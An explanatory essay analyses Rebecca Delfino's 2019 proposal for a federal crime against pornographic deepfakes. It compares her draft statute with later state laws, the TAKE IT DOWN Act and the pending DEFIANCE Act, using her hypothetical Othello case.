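# Rebecca Delfino's Case for a Federal Deepfake Crime, Compared with the Laws That Followed

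## What did Delfino propose in 2019, and why a federal crime?

A pornographic deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. The term dates from late 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted videos that put famous actresses' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. In *Pornographic Deepfakes*, a 2019 article in the *Fordham Law Review*, Rebecca Delfino argued that Congress should make it a federal crime to create or distribute such material, and she drafted a statute to do so. Delfino was then a clinical professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles. A later Loyola Marymount University notice about her comments to the press, *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Were Awful*, lists her as a professor and associate dean.

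The word "deepfake" soon spread to faked audio and video of every kind, and *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) uses it that way. Delfino kept to pornography made by face swapping. Soon after the first videos appeared, another Reddit user released FakeApp, a free program for swapping faces in video, which had until then taken a film studio. It required a reasonably powerful graphics card, a video and a few hundred photographs of the target, which it could collect from Google, Instagram or Facebook. Celebrities were the first targets because so many pictures of them are online. But Reddit users were already trading advice on how to make deepfakes of friends, teachers and former partners, and Delfino expected anyone with a social media account to be at risk. Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub banned the videos but relied on users to report them, and the videos kept appearing.

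Two bodies of law matter to her argument. "Revenge porn" laws make it a crime to distribute a real sexual image of someone without their consent. By the highest of several counts in her footnotes, 46 states and the District of Columbia had such a law, but the federal government did not. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most liability under state law, civil or criminal, for what their users post. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), for example, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a woman's negligence claim after Yahoo failed to remove explicit pictures her former boyfriend had posted. Section 230 does not protect websites from federal criminal law.

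### The gap in existing law

Delfino illustrates the problem with a modern retelling of Shakespeare's Othello. Othello takes many pictures of Desdemona with her consent, none of them nude. They break up after he comes to believe she is having an affair with his friend Cassio. In revenge, he uses a phone app to put her face on a performer's body in a pornographic video, then uploads the video to several social media sites with her contact details. Desdemona goes to the police, who tell her that Othello has broken no law. They also doubt that she is a victim, since she does not own the photographs and only her face appears in the video.

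A prosecutor would have trouble charging Othello under existing criminal laws. Delfino reads the federal cyberstalking statute and many of its state counterparts as requiring that the victim fear death or injury. The threats statutes require a threat to kidnap or injure, and Othello has made no threat. Texas and Florida, among others, also require repeated conduct, so a single posting would not count however far it spread. Hacking laws do not apply because Othello took the pictures himself. Impersonation laws generally apply to people who pose as the victim to commit another wrong, such as fraud. Identity theft charges have worked once or twice. Kevin Bollaert, who ran a revenge porn site and a companion site that charged victims $250 to $350 for removal, received 18 years in prison. A California court convicted him of identity theft and extortion, but posting the pictures was not itself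 the crime.

Desdemona's position in the example is not quite as hopeless as Delfino suggests. Her own survey of state law includes a 2009 California statute that makes it a misdemeanor to electronically distribute someone's personal details or image in order to frighten them and cause third parties to harass them. She thought it might be useful against deepfakes. Because Othello posted Desdemona's contact details with the video, a California prosecutor could try to prove that he meant strangers to harass her. The case would be much harder without those details.

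Revenge porn laws come closest, but legislators wrote them for real pictures. California's offense applies where the people involved understood that the image would stay private, and the Texas offense requires a reasonable expectation of privacy. Desdemona can have no such expectation about a video she never took part in. The laws also require one identifiable person whose body or sexual conduct the image exposes. In a face swap, viewers recognize Desdemona, but the exposed body belongs to a performer they may not recognize. Delfino adds that consent is unclear, since the performer agreed to the original video and Desdemona to the snapshots. This seems her weakest point, because neither woman agreed to the combination, and a court would have little trouble seeing that.

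Delfino also criticized how revenge porn laws handled revenge porn itself. Many required proof that the defendant intended harm or that the victim suffered distress, and a first offense in California, Texas or Florida was a misdemeanor with a maximum of six months to a year in jail.

Delfino left the details of civil claims to other scholars, but she gave reasons to doubt that suing could replace prosecution. Lawsuits are expensive, plaintiffs must sue in their own names, and a judgment against the maker does not bind the website. Many makers also have no money to pay damages, but they can still be imprisoned, a point for which she quotes Chesney and Citron. Criminal punishment also expresses a community's judgment that conduct is intolerable, which she thought important for a harm that falls mostly on women and girls.

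### The two bills she built on

Members of Congress had already introduced two bills that came near the subject. The U.S. Senate's *ENOUGH Act* (2017), short for Ending Nonconsensual Online User Graphic Harassment, would have made revenge porn a federal crime. Senator Kamala Harris introduced it on November 28, 2017, and ProPublica's *ENOUGH Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no major action after that day. The offense was to distribute an intimate image with knowledge or reckless disregard of the person's lack of consent, of their reasonable expectation of privacy and of the harm that could follow. (Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk.)

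The bill excluded simulated acts, which for Delfino presumably ruled out deepfakes, since they are fake by definition. A prosecutor might argue that the sex in a face-swapped video is often real and only the face is false. Desdemona would still have no case, because the bill required the person having sex to be reasonably identifiable, and that person is the performer. The privacy requirement would also be an obstacle for her.

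Senator Ben Sasse introduced the *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act* in the U.S. Senate on December 21, 2018. It had no cosponsors and expired within days. The bill covered fakes only where the defendant intended the distribution to facilitate some other crime or tort (a civil wrong such as defamation). Delfino objected that this let off anyone who made a pornographic deepfake and broke no other law. She also objected that the bill could catch harmless people, using an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. A woman makes a comic deepfake of herself as president and hands out copies at a party, where the band is loud enough to make the party a legal nuisance to the neighbors. Read literally, the bill might make her a federal criminal.

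Delfino also thought the bill's definition was too broad, since it covered any convincing fake of a person's speech or conduct, including computer effects in films. She thought its exemption for all activity protected by the First Amendment was so loose that nearly every defendant could claim parody. The bill's priorities were also political, since the maximum sentence rose from two years in prison to ten for fakes likely to affect elections or other government business, or to facilitate violence.

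### Why federal law

Delfino gave five reasons for a federal crime rather than a series of state ones. The internet crosses state borders, so the maker of a deepfake may live in one state and the victim in another, while the audience is everywhere. She also argued that the law should be uniform, so that protection does not depend on where a victim lives or on whether the police there will pursue a suspect in a state that permits the conduct. She cited revenge porn as a warning, because states had spent about a decade passing uneven laws against it. She wrote that no state had yet criminalized deepfakes, although Virginia had passed a law in 2019.

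Delfino's strongest reason for a federal crime is Section 230. States can copy one another's statutes and cooperate on investigations, but they cannot repeal a federal immunity. That immunity does not apply to federal criminal statutes, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the website itself committed the offense, so much depends on how the statute treats service providers.

A federal crime would also bring in the FBI and the Department of Justice. Delfino describes at length how hard it is to identify deepfake makers, who post anonymously and can hide their internet addresses with software such as Tor. The FBI is better placed than Desdemona to find them. Delfino gives no figures on how often it would succeed, or on how many such cases federal prosecutors would accept.

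Her remaining reason is that a federal crime would signal that the harm is a national concern and encourage search engines and platforms to act voluntarily. In support, she cites a 2013 news report that Google and Microsoft were moving to block child pornography. Federal law had banned that material for decades by then, so the example is poor evidence that companies respond quickly to a criminal statute.

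### The draft statute

Delfino's draft, the Pornographic Deepfake Criminalization Act, combines the offense in the ENOUGH Act with the definition in Sasse's bill. It defines a "deepfake" as an audiovisual record that "would falsely appear to a reasonable observer to be an authentic record" of someone's speech, conduct, image or likeness. A "pornographic deepfake" is one that depicts real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, or shows naked genitals or a female nipple.

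The deception test fits Othello's video, but it may not cover a fake that its maker openly labels as one, because a reasonable observer who reads "deepfake" across the screen would not take the video for an authentic record. The draft covers versions with "a filter or text overlay", but only if the item already meets the basic definition. This is a weakness because Delfino describes the harm as sexual objectification without consent, and a label does not remove that harm.

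Another gap comes from her focus on face swaps. The nudity clause refers to the genitals or nipples "of any individual", and the draft defines an individual as the person whose face or body appears. If software generates the naked body, a defendant could argue that it belongs to nobody. A prosecutor would then have to rely on the clause about sexually explicit conduct. That clause covers simulated conduct and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, but it may not cover a plain nude.

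Delfino's draft makes it a crime to use any means of interstate or foreign commerce to "distribute or create" a pornographic deepfake. Sasse's bill punished creation only "with the intent to distribute". Delfino dropped those words, so her draft covers a person who makes a video and never shows it to anyone. She does not separately defend this in her commentary. The commerce requirement may limit the offense a little, since a prosecutor would have to show that the maker used something like the internet to produce the video.

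Delfino's draft treats both the person whose face appears and the person whose body appears as victims. She reasoned that a performer who agreed to one video had not agreed to appear with someone else's face in another. The draft therefore omits the ENOUGH Act's requirement that the victim be identifiable. Oddly, someone who puts their own face on a performer's body could commit the crime if they ignored the performer's lack of consent and the harm that distribution could cause.

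Under Delfino's proposal, the defendant must know of, or recklessly disregard, both the lack of consent and the harm that distribution could cause. Prosecutors need not prove that harm occurred, that the defendant intended it, or what the defendant's motive was. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had opposed revenge porn laws that did not require intent to harm, while victims' advocates replied that such intent is hard to prove and irrelevant. Delfino offered recklessness as a compromise.

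Delfino's proposal exempts a defendant who has an objectively reasonable belief that "such distribution touches upon a matter of public concern". She took this clause from the ENOUGH Act, and much of her answer to free-speech objections relies on it. But the ENOUGH Act punished only distribution, and she did not change the wording when she made creation a crime too. A satirist who has made a video about a politician but not released it has no distribution to hold a belief about. A court could consider whether the planned distribution would touch on a matter of public concern, or it could decide that the exemption does not apply yet. The wording leaves this unclear, which is a flaw in a statute that carries a prison sentence.

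The maximum sentence is five years, the same as in the ENOUGH Act, or ten for a repeat offense or if the deepfake depicts a minor. The court may also order the destruction of the video, an end to its distribution, its removal by a website, and payment of damages and legal fees to the victims. Delfino regarded these remedies as essential because a prison sentence does not take a video off the internet. The draft does not specify whether a judge may order them before a conviction, or how a criminal court would bind a website that is not a party to the case. It also gives victims no way to demand removal directly. Delfino pointed them to the platforms' own reporting forms and to copyright notices, which are poorly suited to deepfakes because the victim seldom owns the copyright.

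Delfino's proposal exempts service providers for content that others post, unless they intentionally solicit unlawful deepfakes or distribute them "knowingly or with reckless disregard". This is much stricter than the ENOUGH Act, under which a provider that had not solicited the content was liable only if it distributed such content "knowingly and predominantly" and actually knew it was unlawful. The clause is also hard to reconcile with her criticism of Sasse's bill. She warned that the bill's liability for distributors could lead platforms to delete legitimate material in a panic, yet the bill required both actual knowledge that a recording was fake and an intent to facilitate another wrong. Platforms would have more to fear from her recklessness standard. Delfino wanted the clause to push companies into screening uploads, and it might well do so, with the same risk of excessive deletion.

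The closing provisions follow the ENOUGH Act almost word for word. Threatening to commit the offense carries the same penalty as committing it, whether or not the threat is part of an extortion. Prosecutors may bring the case where the defendant or either depicted person lives, or wherever the video is available. The law also applies abroad if the defendant or a depicted person is a U.S. citizen or permanent resident. It exempts law enforcement and intelligence work, good-faith reports of a crime, and documents in legal proceedings.

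### Was she the first?

Delfino overstated her claim when she wrote that nobody before her had concentrated on how the law deals with pornographic deepfakes or had offered a statute as the remedy. Douglas Harris (2019), in *Deepfakes*, an article in the *Duke Law & Technology Review*, had already argued that privacy and other civil claims and the new revenge porn laws could not deal with published pornographic deepfakes of people who are not celebrities, and that a federal criminal statute was necessary. Delfino cites the article twice, once for a count of state laws and once on the failure of revenge porn laws to cover both victims, but she does not mention that Harris had called for a federal crime.

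Others addressed related questions that year. Franks and Waldman (2019), in *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, held that well-crafted criminal laws against harmful deepfakes are possible. Spivak (2019), in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, reviewed the civil claims open to victims and the effect of Section 230. According to BillTrack50, the *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* was introduced in the House on June 12, 2019, months before Delfino's article appeared, but she does not discuss it. Her contribution was narrower than she claimed. She extended Harris's earlier idea from publication to creation and developed it into a full statutory text, which readers can compare clause by clause with the laws passed later.

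## Did the states act, and did that weaken her case for federal law?

By August 2026 every state except Ohio and New Mexico had a law on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). In 2019 Delfino argued against waiting for the states because she expected them to act too slowly and unevenly. They took about seven years, and their laws still differ on basic points, such as whether making a deepfake is a crime.

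### From one state to forty-eight

Virginia acted first, with a bill extending its revenge porn law to deepfakes. The Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019) became law on March 18, 2019. When the law took effect, the security company Sophos reported that offenders faced up to 12 months in jail and a $2,500 fine. Delfino's statement that no state had taken this step was already wrong when her article came out, since its footnotes cite web pages she last visited on November 12, 2019, almost eight months after Virginia acted. She surveyed the laws of only four states (California, Texas, Florida and New York), which may be why she missed Virginia's.

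California also passed a law in 2019, but it only lets victims sue. Hawaii and Georgia followed in 2021. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted nine states with such laws in late 2023 in *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes*. Delfino counted ten in January 2024. The news site The 19th also named ten that March, but its list includes Florida and South Dakota, which MultiState's does not, and omits Louisiana, which MultiState's includes.

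States then began passing laws faster. Legislators in 22 states passed 29 laws on explicit deepfakes in 2024, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* puts the total at 32 states at the start of 2025, 45 by July 10 of that year and 46 by January 9, 2026.

These totals overstate how many states would punish someone like Othello. Ballotpedia includes laws that cover only sexual images of children. *Tracker*, a list of state bills kept by the consumer group Public Citizen, shows that 44 states had a law covering victims of any age by October 20, 2025. Mississippi and West Virginia had laws for minors only, and Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico and Ohio had none. Alaska and Missouri presumably account for the rise to 48. Some of the 44 may let victims sue without making the deepfakes a crime. MultiState's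 2026 page says only that "over half" of states have made explicit deepfakes a crime.

### Five state crimes beside her draft

The table compares Delfino's draft with five state crimes. The sentences are the longest available for a first offense against an adult.

| Law | Is making one a crime? | Mental state or harm | Victim | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delfino's draft | Yes | Knowledge or recklessness about consent and harm | Person whose face or body appears | 5 years |
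| Virginia | No | Malice, and intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | Recognizable person, perhaps also the performer | 12 months |
| New York | No | Intent to harm the victim's welfare | Person depicted | About 1 year |
| California | Only if the maker also distributes it | Serious emotional distress | Person depicted | 6 months |
| Texas (since 2025) | Yes | Knowing production or distribution | Person who appears to be depicted | 1 year |
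| Hawaii | Yes | Intent to cause substantial harm, or revenge | Person depicted | 5 years |

Under Virginia's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty*, Othello could probably be convicted, since he posted Desdemona's contact details with the video in revenge. A stranger who posts a fake of an actress to impress an online forum probably could not, because he does not intend to harass her. But the law does cover videos that put one person's face on another's body. The victim can be anyone whose image the maker used and whom viewers can recognize by face. The performer whose body appears may also count as a victim, since the video shows her nude.

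The Code of Virginia's *Unlawful creation of image of another; penalty* also makes creating images a crime, but it is of little use here. It applies where the person being recorded would have a reasonable expectation of privacy, such as in a bedroom or changing room, and Othello never recorded Desdemona undressed.

Barrett (2025), in *Is Deepfake Pornography Illegal?*, a survey of state crimes, reports that New York also extended its revenge porn law to images created or altered by digitization, but that prosecutors must still prove intent to harm the victim's emotional, financial or physical welfare. In 2024, California added a crime to its penal code section on revenge porn. The crime applies to people who create and distribute realistic sexual images, and it depends on serious emotional distress. Barrett summarizes the test as an intent to cause that distress.

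Extending an existing law is simpler than writing a new one, but it tends to preserve the old law's weaknesses. New York and California kept the motive or distress requirements that Delfino had criticized, and both states appear to be typical. In *Automating Harm*, a student policy paper comparing all 50 states, McRho (2026) found that most still rely on intent and punish only distribution. McRho alone classified the laws, so the general pattern is more reliable than the entry for any one state.

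Texas went further. Its first law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1361*, took effect in September 2023 and applied only to videos "created with the intent to deceive". Two years later legislators replaced it with a much broader offense, the Texas Penal Code's *Unlawful Production or Distribution of Certain Sexually Explicit Media* (2025). It covers still images as well as video, and prosecutors need not prove intent to harm. Consent counts only if the person depicted signed a plain-language agreement that describes the deepfake.

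The revised Texas law also avoids two weaknesses in Delfino's draft. Under that law, labeling the image as fake is not a defense, and the offense expressly includes "computer-generated intimate parts".

Texas legislators also considered the companies that make the software, but Delfino's draft does not address them separately. A developer has a defense if its terms of use prohibit such images and it took active steps to prevent them, such as filtering what users can generate. This implies that a developer without safeguards might be guilty of producing the image, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that it did so knowingly.

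Texas's law is closest to Delfino's draft on conduct and mental state, but it protects only the person who appears to be depicted, not the performer, and has no exemption for matters of public concern. The punishment for a first offense is much lighter than in Delfino's draft, but a repeat offense, or one involving a minor, is a felony with a maximum of ten years, as in her draft. Hawaii matches her five-year maximum for a first offense and also punishes making deepfakes and threatening to disclose them, but prosecutors must prove a harmful or vengeful purpose. Louisiana is harsher, with a range of 5 to 30 years in prison, according to Barrett. Its deepfake law makes it a felony to distribute a deepfake of an adult without consent, but not to make one.

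Delfino proposed a recklessness standard and protection for both people in a face swap, but none of these laws combines the two. Most of the similarities to her draft could have come from existing revenge porn laws, which were also among her models, so they are not evidence that any legislature used it.

### What Delfino told Maryland

Delfino later supported state legislation. In her *Testimony of Professor Rebecca Delfino on Deepfakes* (2023), she told the Maryland General Assembly that criminalizing deepfakes under state law "would be a good start." She also argued for a task force of experts, partly because the internet crosses state borders and federal law already regulates some of it, so any state law would need careful coordination with others.

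By then she knew about Virginia's law, but she told the legislators that only Virginia and California had laws explicitly addressing deepfake pornography. That was out of date, because Hawaii and Georgia had passed theirs in 2021.

She repeated the phrase "a good start" in a second *Testimony of Professor Rebecca Delfino on Deepfakes* (2024) and asked for more. She wrote that every state with a revenge porn law should also criminalize pornographic deepfakes, and that victims should be able to sue. In 2019 she had proposed damages only as part of a criminal case. The change makes sense because a victim who can sue does not need to persuade a prosecutor to take the case.

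Delfino also wrote in this testimony that 46 states "and the federal government now criminalize revenge porn", but the federal government did not. The 2022 federal law on intimate images gives victims a right to sue and creates no crime, as the National Association of Attorneys General explained in August 2025.

Delfino could support state laws and still want a federal one. In her Maryland testimony, she said states "must act" because federal law did not cover pornographic deepfakes, and both statements mention Section 230's protection for websites. Maryland had a law covering victims of any age by October 2025, according to Public Citizen, though there is no evidence that her testimony led to it.

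### Was she right about the states?

Delfino was right about how slowly the states would act in the first few years. Almost five years after Virginia passed its law, only about ten states had followed Virginia or California. The 19th cites one count of nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online in 2019, almost all of them nonconsensual pornography, and another of more than 143,000 new ones posted in 2023. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but deepfakes were clearly spreading much faster than the laws.

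The delay affected a high school teacher in Indiana, who discovered that some of her students had circulated deepfake images of her. State representative Sharon Negele learned that prosecutors could not charge the students under the law at the time, and wrote a bill to extend Indiana's revenge porn law. Both chambers had passed it by March 2024, but it could not help the teacher, because a legislature cannot make past conduct a crime.

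Delfino did not foresee how quickly the remaining states would act. The total rose from about ten to 45 in the 18 months to July 2025, although part of the increase may come from Delfino and Ballotpedia counting differently. Revenge porn laws had taken longer. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims, told The 19th in 2024 that they had spread from three states to 48 in ten years.

Congress was also slower than most states. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025, six years after Virginia acted, and by then at least 32 states had passed laws on explicit deepfakes. Safaryn (2026) concludes in *The Deepfake Dilemma* that state legislatures are leading the movement to criminalize and remove deepfake pornography. In 2019, Delfino was comparing the states' slow progress with a federal law that Congress had yet to pass.

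The states also tried several designs, which would have been harder under a single national law. California and Illinois began with lawsuits, Virginia and New York extended existing crimes, and Louisiana wrote a new one. South Dakota allows a conviction when the defendant acted only for self-gratification, so prosecutors do not have to prove hostility toward the victim. Texas is probably the best example of the benefit of experimenting, because its legislators found their first definition too narrow and replaced it within two years. If Congress had enacted Delfino's draft in 2019, victims nationwide would have had some protection at once, but amending its definition would have taken another act of Congress.

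This is a good argument for state laws but a weaker one against a federal crime, because the country can have both. Delfino's draft has no clause that overrides state law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't displace state laws on AI-generated intimate images either, according to WashU Law's *Non-Consensual Intimate Images (Revenge Porn and Deepfakes)*.

Her prediction of uneven results has held up better. Making a deepfake without sharing it is a crime in Texas but not under Virginia's deepfake law, and the maximum sentence for sharing one varies by state from months to decades. In some states, whether a bill passed depended as much on the legislative calendar as on principle. Public Citizen lists eleven failed bills in Connecticut, which finally passed a measure as part of the state budget.

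Ohio is the clearest remaining gap in state law. Four bills had failed there by October 2025 and two more were pending. Trau reported on November 9 that the state still had no substantial AI regulation and that legislators were unlikely to pass any before their December deadline (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026). Victims there must rely on older state laws or on federal prosecutors, who have already brought a case against an Ohio man, James Strahler.

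State laws have weakened Delfino's argument about websites the least. A state can prosecute Othello, but Section 230 still limits what it can require of the sites that host his video. California had ordered large platforms to block deceptive election content, including deepfakes, but in August 2025 federal judge John Mendez barred the state from enforcing that law against X and Rumble because it conflicted with Section 230. According to Public Citizen's list, California and Florida have had laws since 2025 that place duties on platforms over intimate deepfakes, and a platform could raise the same objection to those.

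States also have trouble getting deepfakes removed. The National Association of Attorneys General notes that many platforms operate from another state or country, beyond the reach of the victim's state government. Some states let a victim ask a court to order the defendant to take the material down, but that is little help when nobody can identify who posted it or when other users have already copied it.

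## How close do the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act come to her draft?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made publishing a pornographic deepfake a federal crime, as Delfino proposed, but making one is still not a federal crime. The Act also gives victims the right to have a platform remove the image within 48 hours, which her draft does not. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people who make deepfakes as well as those who share them. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, but the House had not voted on it by early December.

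### The crime of publishing a digital forgery

The text of the TAKE IT DOWN Act is in AGORA's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. To convict someone of publishing a digital forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant used an online service to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by technical means, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one;
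- the person shown did not consent to its publication;
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what the image shows is not a matter of public concern; and
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

AGORA's own summary describes the Act as a ban on creating forgeries too, but the offense covers only publication.

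Delfino wanted to spare prosecutors from proving either intent to harm or actual harm, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires them to prove one of the two. The Act still covers some people whom Virginia's law does not, such as a stranger who posts a fake of an actress to impress a forum, if she is harmed. But where intent is hard to prove, the victim may have to testify about her distress, which Delfino hoped to avoid. The Act is harsher than her draft in one respect, because if harm occurred, prosecutors need not show that the defendant knew of the risk or ignored it.

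Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Delfino's draft also protects a defendant who makes a reasonable mistake about whether what an image shows is a matter of public concern. The Act does, however, require prosecutors to prove that it is not.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act may leave a gap because it does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service noted in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that a court might not apply the word to an image sent to one person by email or direct message. One federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing, but in a case about a different section of the Communications Act. Delfino's "distribute" would more clearly cover Othello if he sent the video only to Cassio.

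For victims under 18, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. They do not have to prove harm, lack of consent or the absence of public concern. The offense excludes child pornography and obscene images of child sexual abuse, which older federal laws cover.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor, compared with five and ten in Delfino's draft. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 if the victim is a minor, but only if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. Under Delfino's draft, any intentional threat carries the full penalty. But the Act requires the court to order restitution to the victim, while her draft leaves remedies to the judge's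 discretion.

### The duty to remove images

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the person shown, or a representative, can send the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to any that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

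Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up the process. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty, even against nonprofit organizations, which are usually outside its authority. It has also opened a website where people can report platforms that fail to remove deepfakes, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*.

Careless drafting left some doubt about whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty covers deepfakes. The criminal offenses distinguish "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service therefore thought a court might limit the duty to real images. The duty is probably better read as covering both, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction.

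Delfino hoped platforms would screen uploads. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires them to remove a video only after the victim complains, so she must find it first, and find it again whenever someone posts an altered copy. But she does not need a prosecutor to take her case to have it removed.

### The right to sue

When Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act in 2022, it gave people a federal right to sue anyone who discloses intimate images of them without consent. The law does not mention altered images, and in 2025 the Congressional Research Service considered it unsettled whether the law covered deepfakes.

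The DEFIANCE Act would expand that right to include them. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand on the bill, a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue people who knowingly create or distribute it, who ask for a copy and get one, or who keep a copy in order to pass it on. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored that possibility.

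Under the DEFIANCE Act, victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. Courts could add punitive damages and legal fees, and order the defendant to delete the images. Victims would have ten years to sue, starting when they discover the deepfake or turn 18, whichever is later.

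These terms meet some of Delfino's objections to relying on lawsuits. She worried that plaintiffs must sue in their own names, and the bill would let courts allow a pseudonym and seal documents. Plaintiffs might also find a lawyer more easily if they could recover legal fees. But a $150,000 judgment is worth little against a defendant who has no money, and this problem was one of her main reasons for preferring prosecution.

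The bill would probably do little about websites. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in June 2024 because she thought platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. Her fear seems exaggerated, since Section 230 has no exception for private lawsuits of this kind. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group, supports the bill partly because it targets the people who make and spread the images rather than the platforms.

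On December 2, 2026, the bill was still waiting in the House. Semblen found that eight members of Congress were on record supporting it, none were against it, and the other 525 had not stated a position. CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) that Hilton had gone back on November 17 to ask for a vote. Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before its December break.

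### The three texts side by side

| | Delfino's draft | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Crime | Not a crime | Victim may sue |
| Publication | Crime | Crime | Victim may sue |
| Mental state | Knowledge or recklessness about consent and harm | Knowing publication | Knowledge or recklessness about consent |
| Harm | No proof of actual harm | Intended or actual harm, for adults | Fixed damages available instead of actual losses |
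| Public concern | Reasonable belief protects the defendant | Prosecutors must prove there is none | Semblen lists no rule |
| Face and body | Protects both people | Protects an identifiable person, but seldom the performer | Protects the person shown |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years; 10 for a repeat offense or a minor | 2 years; 3 for a minor | No prison sentence |
| Platforms | Guilty if they solicit deepfakes or recklessly distribute them | Must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request | No removal duty |
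| Remedies | Damages, fees, destruction and removal, if the judge agrees | Restitution and forfeiture, plus removal on request | $150,000 or $250,000, or actual damages; deletion orders |
| Reach abroad | Applies if the defendant or a person shown is a U.S. citizen or permanent resident | Covers foreign commerce, with no citizenship rule | Semblen lists no rule |

### Four versions of the Othello case

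Othello is guilty under both Delfino's draft and the TAKE IT DOWN Act because he posted the video in revenge, knowing that Desdemona had not agreed to it. The Act also lets her have platforms remove the video without waiting for his arrest. The DEFIANCE Act would let her sue him for at least $150,000. Because he also posted her contact details, she could argue that the case involved harassment and claim $250,000.

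**He makes the video and keeps it.** Only Delfino's draft makes this a crime, and only if prosecutors can meet its interstate commerce requirement. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would apply if he threatened to publish the video to frighten or coerce Desdemona. Semblen's summary of the DEFIANCE Act lists making a deepfake separately from holding one with intent to share it. On that reading, Desdemona could sue him even if he never meant to show it to anyone, though she would first have to find out that it existed.

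**He posts the video with a label saying it is fake.** The label may help Othello under Delfino's draft, and it may also help him under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires a forgery to be indistinguishable from a real image "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person". He could argue that the whole includes a label stamped across the picture. A prosecutor would have a better answer if the label were in a caption, since the video itself would look just as real. Under the DEFIANCE Act, a label is no defense.

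**The performer complains.** Only Delfino's draft clearly protects her. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, she must be identifiable, perhaps by a birthmark. Even then, a prosecution would probably fail because she voluntarily exposed her body in a commercial film. The Act's removal section does not exclude voluntary exposure, so if viewers can identify her, she may be able to have the video taken down even though nobody has committed a crime against her. It is less certain whether the DEFIANCE Act protects her. She is shown in the deepfake, but Othello would argue that only Desdemona is its subject.

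### Where the similarities come from

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shares several features with Delfino's draft, including an exclusion for matters of public concern, a ban on threatening to publish, and exceptions for police work and legal proceedings. She took all of these from the ENOUGH Act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks the features she added or changed, such as making creation a crime, protecting performers, and holding reckless platforms criminally liable. This suggests that the Act and her draft had a common source, rather than that the Act was based on her article.

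The TAKE IT DOWN Act also excludes images of what a person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, a condition that Delfino left out. She notes a similar exception in the Intimate Privacy Protection Act, which Representative Jackie Speier introduced in 2016 and members of Congress later revised into the ENOUGH Act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act therefore seems to descend from these bills, though the wording doesn't prove which one its drafters started from, because lawmakers often reuse language from earlier bills. The Act does explicitly take its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law that allows lawsuits over such images.

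The DEFIANCE Act is closer than the TAKE IT DOWN Act to Delfino's draft in how it treats the creation of deepfakes and recklessness. But the ENOUGH Act already included recklessness, and Sasse's bill already covered creation, though more narrowly.

The political pressure for the TAKE IT DOWN Act came largely from cases in schools. From October 2023, reports emerged of students using "nudify" apps to turn ordinary pictures of classmates into explicit ones. Elliston Berry, a Texas student, was 14 when a classmate did this to her. Berry, other young victims and their families appealed to Congress, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the act in response, as Beck recounts. Senator Cory Booker briefly delayed it over vague language and criminal penalties that he thought might be too broad. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it in April.

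### The first prosecutions

On September 8, 2026, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person sentenced in a case under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He received 15 years in prison, as Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Beck lists one count of publishing digital forgeries, two of cyberstalking and one of producing child abuse images. Only the forgery count falls under the new crime, and it carries at most two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years must come from older offenses.

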